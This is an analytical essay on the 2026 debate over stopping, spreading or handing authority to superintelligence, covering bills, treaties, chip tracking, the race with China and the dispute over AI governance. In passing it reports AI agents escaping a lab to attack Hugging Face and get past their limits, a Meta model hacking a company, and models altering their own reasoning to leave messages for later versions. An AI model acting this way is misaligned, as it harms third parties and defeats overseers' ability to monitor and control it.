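The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on 22 October 2025 and later more than 71,000. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, including five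 Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from left and right. Altman and Amodei, who both signed a one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023, did not sign this statement.

The statement has broad support partly because its wording leaves a lot open. People who never want superintelligence can sign it alongside people who want it later. Mowshowitz (thezvi), who signed, put the second reading in his title, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The first condition might also be very hard to meet. If researchers keep disagreeing about the risk as widely as they do now, a conditional prohibition could last indefinitely.

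David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, wants more than a ban on superintelligence. He told The Indian Express that regulation was not enough and that the world needed an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium" on frontier AI development. The moratorium would have no set end date but would not necessarily be permanent. It would also halt the training of models that nobody claims are superintelligent, because he thinks more powerful AI of any kind brings the danger closer.

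### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause.

The permanent ban covers AI that outperforms people intellectually in most areas, and AI that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, first defined superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their proposal, as AI that could match or exceed people across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition might have covered models already in use. The later wording is narrower, but it still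 leaves unclear whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert.

Either definition alone would be awkward to enforce, since a regulator might not learn that a system could disempower humanity until a company had built it. The temporary pause has a simpler test and would apply at once to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Today's frontier models are trained with far more than 10²⁵ operations, so the pause would also cover many models well behind the frontier.

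The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. It would also oversee the destruction of any superintelligence, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints the sponsors' press release. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that would dissolve a company and permanently end its business.

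Sanders's office argued that the companies had promised to halt if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, but had taken no meaningful steps to back up that promise. OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks in August, although Sanders may not consider that a meaningful step.

Some employees of the companies support the bill, including Cerón Uribe and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. On 30 November, Casar was still urging colleagues to pass it. If it does not pass, it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3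 January 2027, and he and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

### Could anyone enforce a stop?

An American law would not bind developers elsewhere. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the American pause would begin whether or not other countries joined. MIRI would start with an international agreement, and in November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues there published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold, and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models.

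#### Hidden training

A country or company might sign the treaty and then train a forbidden model in secret. Scher and colleagues rely mainly on tracking chips to prevent this. Frontier training needs very large numbers of specialised chips, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all the most advanced ones. Under the treaty, anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to keep them in a declared facility, where inspectors could check how the chips were being used.

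Some arithmetic shows why the limit is so low. An H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and might achieve about 40% of that in training. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A thousand, which would fit in an ordinary building, would need about a month. Inspectors would therefore have to follow chips from the factory onwards and find those already sold, because they could not rely on spotting giant data centres from the air. Tracking chips is harder, and the job grows every month.

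The idea has spread beyond MIRI. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) describes how YouTube creators are campaigning for chip monitoring and an oversight body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

#### Better methods

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If training today's frontier models takes around 10²⁷ operations, a model at the treaty's limit would use a thousandth of that. Ten halvings would make up the difference, so at the past rate a permitted training run could match today's frontier in less than seven years.

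The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Supporters can argue that progress would slow anyway without large experiments to test new ideas. But inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can monitor research, and a ban would restrict what scientists may study and publish. Scher and colleagues think their treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but concede that advances in AI could weaken it. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist.

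#### Lost benefits

A stop could lead to more deaths if AI would otherwise have cured diseases sooner. Supporters of a stop reply that they want to keep today's AI and develop specialised tools for science and medicine. That answers only part of the objection, since a superintelligence might find cures that those tools would miss.

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths. Delaying it by a year would still save more lives than it lost if the delay reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to reduce it by about 7 points. By this rough calculation, someone who put the total risk at 5% should wait no more than about seven years, even if waiting removed all of it. The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them makes the case for waiting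 far stronger.

#### Authoritarian states going first

Trump says that slowing American AI would help China, and Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears authoritarian states. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if nobody can control a superintelligence, it would kill the people of the country that built it along with everyone else, so Chinese leaders have the same reason to stop as American ones. This reply works only if leaders in both countries accept that a superintelligence could not be controlled. A government that thought it could control one would still have a reason to cheat on a pause.

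Sanders compares the problem with nuclear arms control, pointing out that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", negotiated a treaty with the communist Mikhail Gorbachev. Some developers say they would welcome something similar. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release about an earlier bill, Sanders's office noted that Hassabis said in January he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. Meeting that condition would depend mostly on verification.

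Countries outside the treaty would still be a problem. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. He accepts the risk of war because he thinks a completed superintelligence would be worse. People who think extinction is much less likely could reasonably fear the bombing more than the superintelligence.

### Stop the race, or survive it

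*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, divides people who agree that superintelligence is dangerous into those trying to stop the race by international agreement and those trying to make superintelligence go well even if the race continues. It replies to Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, who had divided AI safety into people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who don't want to race at all. The essay, written by someone who works on stopping the race, argues that Tegmark's division would turn potential allies against each other.

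People who want to stop the race criticize those preparing to survive it, partly because safety work at a frontier developer can make the company look responsible while it continues to build. Westover and Sheffield warn that case-by-case regulation could similarly give dangerous development "a stamp of approval". The essay also suggests that sincere safety researchers adopt the views of ambitious colleagues who have convinced themselves that their own company must reach superintelligence first, and so become reluctant to say publicly that a stop would be good. It adds, without giving figures, that far more money goes into surviving the race than into stopping it.

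The other group fears that a campaign to stop would do harm if it only partly succeeded. It might stop only the careful companies, or push the work into secret government programmes. One commenter on the essay also worries that the institutions needed for a pause could become a stifling bureaucracy that made sensible AI development harder, and that the longer a pause lasted, the more likely something would be to go wrong. Governments may also refuse to act until they have seen a frightening demonstration. Some people therefore want a careful developer to reach that point first, use its system to convince world leaders to act, and then use its lead to work on safety. That plan requires the careful developer to stay ahead, which is what those trying to stop the race want to prevent.

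The essay argues that many of these objections compare a stop with the wrong alternative. A negotiated stop may well be worse than a plan in which the United States uses its whole lead to work on safety, but nobody has guaranteed that plan. A stop should instead be compared with what will probably happen if countries don't coordinate. This is a good reply to people who merely think a stop is unlikely, because they can support it while they prepare for its failure. It doesn't answer someone who expects that trying for a stop would produce a badly designed one, and the essay accepts that some versions could be worse than no stop at all.

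Some researchers already support both kinds of work. In July 2026 AI company employees published a statement, also called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Diario TI reported that 1,386 such employees had signed it by 6 October. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of deliberately slowing frontier AI. Any ban, which the statement does not request, would need many of the same tools, including a way for each country to check how the others are using their chips.

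## Keep building and spread the technology widely

Some opponents of a coordinated slowdown fear that it would concentrate power in a few companies. Some fear that it would give China the lead, and some doubt that AI is dangerous enough to need a slowdown. People often make more than one of these arguments, although the arguments don't depend on each other and sometimes conflict.

### Many developers instead of one

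Mark Zuckerberg has made the fullest case for spreading superintelligence widely. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), he argues that developers could not align a single superintelligence to be good for everybody, even given enough time, because people want incompatible things and the system would have to put some people's values above others'. He would rather give each person an agent that pursues that person's goals. The agents and rival developers would then keep one another in check, as competing interests do in a democracy.

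One of his examples is a lawsuit. If only one side had a superintelligent lawyer, that side could win with a bad case, but if both sides had one, the fairer argument would have a better chance. Similarly, he says that one person with superhuman hacking ability could break into almost anything, but if everyone had that ability, defenders could use it to find and fix weaknesses.

Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous course is for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them to themselves, even if their reasons are responsible, because nobody else would have a system able to check theirs. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he worries more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others discuss.

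This is also his case for open weights, which means publishing a trained model's parameters so that anyone can run or alter it. In Meta's July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he wanted to share the benefits broadly but said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A year later he called restrictions on open models a mistake. Meta released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised those of a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2. But he committed Meta only to "some" open releases, so it can still keep its best models private.

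Open models suit Meta's business, but some of Meta's opponents also defend them. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has tried to destroy what it calls Meta's surveillance business, found the essay ridiculous and self-serving but agreed that open AI protects people against rule by oligarchs.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, shares the worry about concentrated power but does not oppose a slowdown. In June he warned against letting a few powerful firms control AI, as *Microsoft CEO warns AI's future can't be monopolized* (Okemwa, 2026) reported. In a 13 September post quoted in *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing* (Raj, 2026), he wrote that superintelligence "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and that both closed and open models should thrive. He also welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators. The fear of concentrated power is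 therefore mainly a reason to care who runs a slowdown. A public regulator with many independent evaluators would address more of this fear than a pact between three companies would.

#### Whether copies check the danger or multiply it

Spreading a dangerous ability is safer where defence can keep up with attack. In cybersecurity, one repair can protect every computer that runs the same software. Zuckerberg points out that Hugging Face used widely available open models to patch its systems after the July attack. Defence is harder in biology, because a vaccine takes months to develop and manufacture and an attacker might need to succeed only once.

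Suppose a million people had a model that could help them start a pandemic, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one would do it is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. If only a thousand people had the model, the chance would be about 0.1%. These invented numbers show how a tiny risk per person can become a large risk for everyone.

Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would control the physical materials, speed up the approval of cures and change course if harmful cases appeared. With open weights, changing course might come too late, because a developer cannot recall a model that others have already downloaded or stop them from removing its safeguards.

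Wide distribution gives less protection against misaligned models than against misuse. Zuckerberg's plan relies on agents with different goals, but copies of one model have the same training and probably the same faults. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated instead of stopping one another. They all belonged to OpenAI, so the attack doesn't show that models from rival developers would cooperate.

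He also argues that if billions of people come to trust personal agents, developers must have solved alignment. But users can judge only the behaviour they see, which doesn't show how a system would behave once it could take over.

Zuckerberg himself raises the most serious problem with his plan. He writes that a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity. If that system ran on 1% of the world's computing power, it would produce more intelligence than the other 99%. He suggests that several developers might reach self-improvement at about the same time. He also wants developers to build enough computing capacity to stay competitive while devoting "the significant majority" of it to people's own goals.

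However, people whose agents have most of the computing power might still not have most of the intelligence. Suppose their agents had 90% of the computing power and a self-improving system had 10%. If that system became 100 times as efficient and the agents did not, it would have about 11 times their effective power. To restore the balance, developers would have to pass the system's improvements on to everyone else quickly and make sure that it did not hide any. They would need to control the system to do that, so a balance of power does not remove the need for alignment.

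### The race with China

President Trump told reporters in Ireland on 13 September that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that "whoever wins with AI wins". Senator John Cornyn said the same day that companies were free to slow down but that the nation's adversaries would not. Both remarks appear in Huang and Isaac's New York Times report, *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. If only American companies slowed down, China could catch up and gain the military and economic advantages of the best AI. Zuckerberg adds that the leading country's values will spread with its models. He thinks falling behind would almost certainly be a bigger and longer-lasting security problem than any particular fault in the technology.

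In September, David Sacks made a different argument from Trump's, though people often group the two together on this question. Sacks was Trump's AI and crypto czar from January 2025 to March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable. In a post, he objected to regulation but told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, which was bad advice if an American slowdown would give China the lead.

#### How large the lead is

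Many of the estimates come from people with an interest in the answer. Zuckerberg writes that competitors copy innovations within months and that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable", but he offers no measurement. Amodei estimates 6 to 12 months. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China would win because it had cheaper energy and looser rules. The Trump administration had just kept its ban on selling Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, according to Euro2day's *CEO Nvidia*.

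Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying from 4 to 14 months. That fits Amodei's range. The comparison covers only models that outsiders can test, so it is weak evidence about unreleased models on either side. It also predates the events of the summer.

The one-month delay that Zuckerberg worries about would use up about a seventh of a seven-month lead. He may also overstate how fast China is building. He writes that countries like China bring more than a gigawatt of nuclear capacity online every other week, which would mean about 26 large reactors a year. China has only about 60 reactors. But it is adding electricity from all sources very quickly, so his broader point about infrastructure may still be right.

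A month's delay in America might also shorten its lead by less than a month. If Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models, slower American progress would leave them less to copy, though nobody knows how much this would slow them. Zuckerberg defends distillation, a form of copying in which one model is trained on another's outputs, as a principle the open ecosystem depends on.

Open weights are hard to reconcile with the race, because a model that an American company publishes is available in China the same day. At the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 14 September 2026, Jensen Huang said that national borders are hard to draw because anyone can download and adapt an open model, according to Kiến Thức's *Jensen Huang nói AI đã bước vào kỷ nguyên siêu trí tuệ*. He also said the race depends partly on how well a country puts AI to use in its businesses, schools and laboratories.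 Zuckerberg answers that much of the world will use open models, and that it's better for those models to be American. That is a good reason to publish models somewhat behind the frontier, but publishing the best ones would give away the lead he wants to protect.

#### Whether a lead helps without control

A country that could control its system could use it for defence, or give up some of its lead to work on safety. But Yudkowsky and Soares's reply about authoritarian states applies here too, because a lead protects nobody if the leading country cannot control what it builds.

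People who worry about both losing control of superintelligence and a Chinese victory have to weigh one against the other. Someone who thought losing control would be five times as bad should accept a slowdown that cut the chance of it by one percentage point, even if the slowdown raised the chance of a Chinese victory by four. Trump avoids the comparison by saying that critics are "bringing up things that won't happen". If he is right, slowing down would make a Chinese victory more likely and have almost no benefit. But then his case depends mostly on his confidence that AI is safe, and the argument about China adds little for anyone who doesn't share that confidence.

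Zuckerberg, who is more careful, concedes that if American companies were more than a few months ahead, taking extra time to deal with new risks might be safer. So he and Amodei both think the right pace depends partly on the size of the lead. The argument also applies only to a slowdown that China doesn't join. Huang himself wanted to discuss global standards for AI at a White House dinner with Xi Jinping in September, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?*.

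### Safety as ordinary engineering

Huang was the best-known defender of the view that AI safety is an engineering problem like any other. He no longer runs Nvidia. NPR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang steps down amid alleged spy scandal* (2026) reports that the company announced his departure on 12 November, after opening an investigation into his personal conduct. Nvidia named its finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive and said it expected no interruption to its product plans. Huang's statements therefore describe the company's position while he led it.

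That position hardened over a few weeks. In August, Huang said AI developers should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). By 19 September he had told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. On 24 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* that he had called existential fears "not grounded on science".

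Huang's 0% covers a shorter period than Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, which covers a decade, so someone could think disaster before 2030 very unlikely and still accept Hubinger's figure. Huang also uses the word superintelligence differently. He told the All-In audience that it had already arrived in narrow tasks such as driving and analysing proteins. Systems can outperform people at such tasks without raising the problem of how to control a system that outperforms people at nearly everything.

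Huang's more substantial argument is that engineers should separate faults they can observe, reproduce and fix from speculation about the end of civilisation. He wants test environments, independent assessments and layers of monitoring, much like audits in other industries. He describes recursive self-improvement as a combination of familiar techniques, such as reinforcement learning, artificial training data and AI help with programming. He says companies can do that research in the laboratory and check the results before releasing a product to the public.

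He thinks existing law is enough because AI companies already must obey product liability and cybersecurity laws. In Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*, he suggests that some companies asking for a slowdown want relief from existing laws. Amazon takes a milder version of this view. It told reporters that it did not see "a choice between progress and safety" and that companies should release models only after rigorous testing.

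#### Why Zuckerberg refused a joint slowdown

Zuckerberg made a similar argument on 15 September, three days after Amodei called for pacing. He wrote that every developer had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and could slow down by itself if it needed to. He argued that users won't want agents that disobey them, so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*. Companies also face "significant liability" for harm, as ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports. He offered Meta's delay of Muse as proof that a company could slow down without asking its rivals to go first. He still held this view on 26 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

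Zuckerberg rejects a shared pace but accepts several other limits. Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that he called independent evaluators "industry best practice" and wanted more of them, from more varied backgrounds. Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for its releases. He even wrote in his August essay that developers should "coordinate and adjust" if a self-improving system shows any sign of harmful behaviour. He didn't say what would count as a sign, or how rivals with no prior arrangements would coordinate in time.

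#### What the incidents of 2026 show

The engineering view fits some of what happened in 2026. The Hugging Face attack did limited damage, and OpenAI investigated it and repaired weaknesses before resuming training. Engineers have made many dangerous machines reliable by learning from failures like this. Nvidia also treated the breaches as a problem to solve. Hong (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* that by early October the company was stepping in to prevent more of them.

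But the attack happened during a test, before any customer had used the product. Customers who avoid disobedient agents can put little pressure on a company over models they have never seen. Huang's distinction between laboratory research and public products also did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents got out of the laboratory without being released. OpenAI noticed only after the attack was over, and its agents got past their limits again in September. One of Meta's models also hacked another company days before Zuckerberg published his essay, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026).

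Engineers also have to see faults before they can fix them. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described an incident in which OpenAI found models had altered their own written reasoning to leave messages for later versions of themselves. If models can tamper with the record engineers use to monitor them, some faults may stay hidden until they cause harm.

Liability law is also limited because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. The threat of a lawsuit therefore covers only part of the damage from a large enough disaster, and it would be no use if nobody survived to sue. The incidents count against the claim that companies' existing incentives are enough, because companies with those incentives let models break into other people's computers several times in one year. The incidents don't refute the engineering view, since all of them were small enough to recover from.

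### Doubts that current methods will get there

Yann LeCun thinks the argument about controlling superintelligence is premature. He helped develop neural networks, the technology behind today's models, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in late 2025 to start his own company. He argues that language models learn mostly from text and so lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and a working understanding of the physical world. He expects human-level AI to need systems that learn how the world behaves and plan by predicting the results of their actions.

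One of his arguments, which he gave in lectures in 2023, is about accumulating errors. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer has about a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer about 0.005%. This calculation's weak point is its assumption that the model cannot recover from a mistake. Newer models often notice and correct mistakes in their reasoning, so longer reasoning can make an answer more reliable.

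A claimed mathematical proof from late 2026 makes LeCun's doubts harder to sustain. On 20 November, Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Three days later, Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, described the work as unchecked. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* says that the proof has passed several important computer checks, and that independent mathematicians quoted in Scientific American consider it almost certainly valid. But Alpoge guided the model, and success in mathematics, where a computer can check each step, doesn't show that a model understands the physical world.

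LeCun could still be right that language models will stall before superintelligence. That would give the world more time, but it would still have to work out how to control advanced AI, because his own research aims at human-level AI by another route. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not superintelligent, so AI can be dangerous even if he is right.

### Meta's AI chief in November

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence work, takes nearly the opposite view of current methods. On 22 November he wrote on X that superintelligence was arriving, and that what still kept models from greatly surpassing people in every field was "no longer intelligence" but practical matters such as specialised knowledge and experiments. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or of a system 1,000 times smarter than people in every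 field. He opposed handing society over to AI and said the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path".

Wang did not say whether Meta was on that path. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes a second post in which he praised the Muse delay and Zuckerberg's call for developers to use most of their computing power to serve people. He did not endorse a joint slowdown, so his warning does not reverse Meta's policy.

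Wang's view is still hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's August essay. Zuckerberg expects people to stay in control if enough of them have their own superintelligence. Wang doubts whether people can control a system that far beyond them at all, and giving everyone a copy would not make any copy easier to control.

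## Who should be in charge once AI surpasses people

Even if researchers solved alignment, people would still have to settle what an obedient superintelligence should do and how much it should decide for itself. Handover means passing major decisions about society from people to AI systems. It could be a deliberate choice, but Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks it could also happen without anyone choosing it. He explained how in *The Silent Consensus*, which OpenAI published in November 2026 as his view, not the company's. The title refers to his impression that many people in the AI industry expect humans to lose their leading role in the world but seldom say so openly.

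### How competition could push people out

Ball describes a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods. If they do all this better than people working with AI, human managers only slow the company down. Its owners then have a strong reason to stop intervening, and those who continue lose business to competitors who have stopped. Ball thinks that if this happened throughout the economy, people would give up control of commerce, and markets might come to serve machines as much as people.

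The pressure to drop human review would grow as AI improved, because waiting for a person takes up a larger share of a project's time as everything else speeds up. As a made-up example, suppose a project takes 90 hours of work and 10 hours of human review. Dropping the review saves a tenth of the time. If AI then does the work 100 times faster, the work takes 0.9 hours, and the 10-hour review makes up about 92% of the total. Dropping the review would then let a company finish projects about 12 times as fast.

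Every owner might prefer that all companies kept human review, but the only company to keep it would be at a disadvantage against its competitors. A government could solve this by making human approval mandatory for every company, as it does with other safety rules. Ball's argument also assumes that people add only delay, which isn't true where they catch mistakes that AI misses or where customers want to deal with a person.

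States are a harder case, because no government stands above them to make such a rule. Ball had already argued in an August essay, *Introducing Intelligence Age*, that rulers have always needed soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers, who can keep them in check by refusing to cooperate. Ball fears that autonomous weapons, automated offices and revenue from data centres could make this cooperation unnecessary. *Liberty by Design* gives the example of soldiers, most of whom would never fire on civilians even under a direct order, a refusal that a commander with a fully automated army wouldn't face.

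A government might automate its forces for reasons that its citizens accept. In February 2026 Amodei argued on CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first (Mills, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Axios, 2026). If both sides reasoned this way, both would have armies that needed few soldiers. Citizens on each side would lose a check on their own government, even though neither government had set out to remove it.

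Ball warns that people can lose power even while they keep voting for their representatives. Altman described a similar danger in 2025, when he said that society might come to rely on systems it couldn't understand and "veer off in a sort of strange direction" without anyone acting maliciously (The Washington Times, 2025).

No company or state has yet gone through this process, so Ball's account is a forecast. He is also unsure how it would end. Machines that cared about people might look after them well, a few people might rule the rest, or everyone might lose influence together.

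### Five views of who should decide

People who think about this deliberately hold at least five views, which differ in how much they leave for humans to decide.

| View | What people would still decide | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| People keep final authority permanently | All major questions, with AI as an adviser or tool | People being able to overrule systems far more capable than they are |
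| AI takes over tasks but does not govern | Laws, aims and who holds power | A line between tasks and government that holds in practice |
| AI governs once it is demonstrably better | Whether to hand over, and perhaps little afterwards | People being able to judge an AI's rule before it becomes permanent |
| AI successors are acceptable or desirable | Possibly nothing | Machines being able to carry on what is valuable about people |
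| Nobody should build superintelligence | Everything, including how to use weaker AI | Countries being able to enforce a ban |

People's predictions about who will be in charge often differ from their preferences. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone building AI at a large company who expected a (hopefully benevolent) AI to rule over humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived and thought it much better than everyone dying. Counting him as a supporter of handover would be misleading. Ball similarly told Mills that the view is extremely common in AI safety circles, but that people who hold it don't always think it is good.

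Ball himself wants people to keep their authority permanently. In the Harvard lecture of 22 October that he adapted into his essay, he argued that humanity should stay in control because it built civilisation. In his view, AI systems could join the conversation, but it should remain a human one. He calls this attitude "human chauvinism". The Harvard Salient's account of the lecture, *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, objects that he never explains what makes people valuable other than being human. The objection has some force, since having built something is rarely a sufficient reason to keep running it.

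According to The Harvard Salient, his remedies include restricting some knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. He prefers agreements and incentives to direct regulation, which might drive development underground. Keeping AI under human authority in this way might give a few people a great deal of power, yet in August Ball had written that no company or small group should control the economy or the basic structure of society.

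### The quarrel of November 2026

On 25 November, Mills reported that executives at rival companies were opposing a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees had agreed on handing over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. The executives had not criticised Anthropic by name.

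Wang wrote in his 22 November post that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" and that all humans should have more agency. Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Earlier in the year, he and Pachocki wrote that an important long-term role for people would be deciding what is worth doing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Musk, by contrast, has said for more than a decade that superintelligence would leave people "like pet Labradors".

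Mills also collected remarks by Amodei. In February he told the New York Times that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In 2024 he said AI systems might one day lead research projects and give orders to the humans working on them. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his essay from the same year, describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he has said people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even where they make worse decisions. Anthropic's spokesperson said Amodei had often advocated human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

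Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. For thousands of years, he wrote, defenders of autocracy have claimed that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this. Even if it is true, he thinks people shouldn't give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and he applies the same argument to government by AI. He separates government from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thinks automation often saves lives. He still sees reasons to limit automation in such tasks, including lost jobs and the danger of letting AI build its successors unsupervised. Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic in 2024 after helping to lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, also disowned the "silent consensus".

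Some critics didn't believe the denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. One piece of evidence is an old company slide that became public through litigation. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* attributes the slide to Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. The slide contains a question about the company's vision for a better world and, in brackets, a possible answer, "utopia ruled by god in a box".

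Most of the remarks Mills collected fit Amodei's denial, because they concern medicine, research or defence, not government. The passage about distributing resources is harder to reconcile with the denial, since deciding who gets what is a large part of politics. But Amodei offered that passage as one possible future and added that the AI's judgements could derive from human values. The slide is weak evidence about Amodei, since a colleague wrote it several years ago and phrased it as a question.

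The evidence about Anthropic's employees is harder to judge. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and that support is higher inside the companies. Teslo published her essay only three weeks after moving to San Francisco, so the figure is best treated as a rough guess. Public denials are not very informative either, because executives would have good reason to disown handover even if they privately supported it. Williams says the idea is extremely unpopular with the public, and Mills reports that some AI leaders fear talk of it is feeding a political backlash.

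Obsolete raises a different objection, which applies even if Amodei is entirely sincere. It argues that a democratic process would start with deciding whether to build a technology meant to replace human labour, and that the companies have already made that decision for everyone. Amodei told CBS in September that some combination of elected governments might share oversight of the technology, but that setting this up would take years. He has also written that AI powerful enough to need such oversight could arrive in 2027.

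### Where delegating tasks becomes giving up authority

Courts show how hard it could be to give AI tasks without also letting it govern. At first an AI might only find precedents for a judge, who reads them and decides the case. Later it might draft rulings. As its drafts improved, the court could take more cases, until the judge had to approve perhaps 2,000 drafts in an eight-hour day, or one every 14 seconds. Her signature would still make each ruling legally binding, but in practice the AI would be deciding the cases.

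People could still hold authority over such a court. A losing party might be able to appeal to a judge with time to hear the case properly, and the legislature could change the law that the AI applied or replace the AI altogether. People would lose much of that authority if appeals went to a second AI whose reasoning no judge could follow, and nearly all of it if the courts' AI also ruled on whether the legislature was allowed to replace it. Each change might look like a sensible way to clear a backlog, so this could happen without anyone having voted for government by AI.

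Losing skills would make these changes harder to reverse. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) argues that handing AI tasks that require wisdom and skill weakens the expertise institutions depend on. Judges learn partly by deciding ordinary cases. If AI decided most of those cases for a generation, few judges might be able to tell when to overrule it, even if the law still let them.

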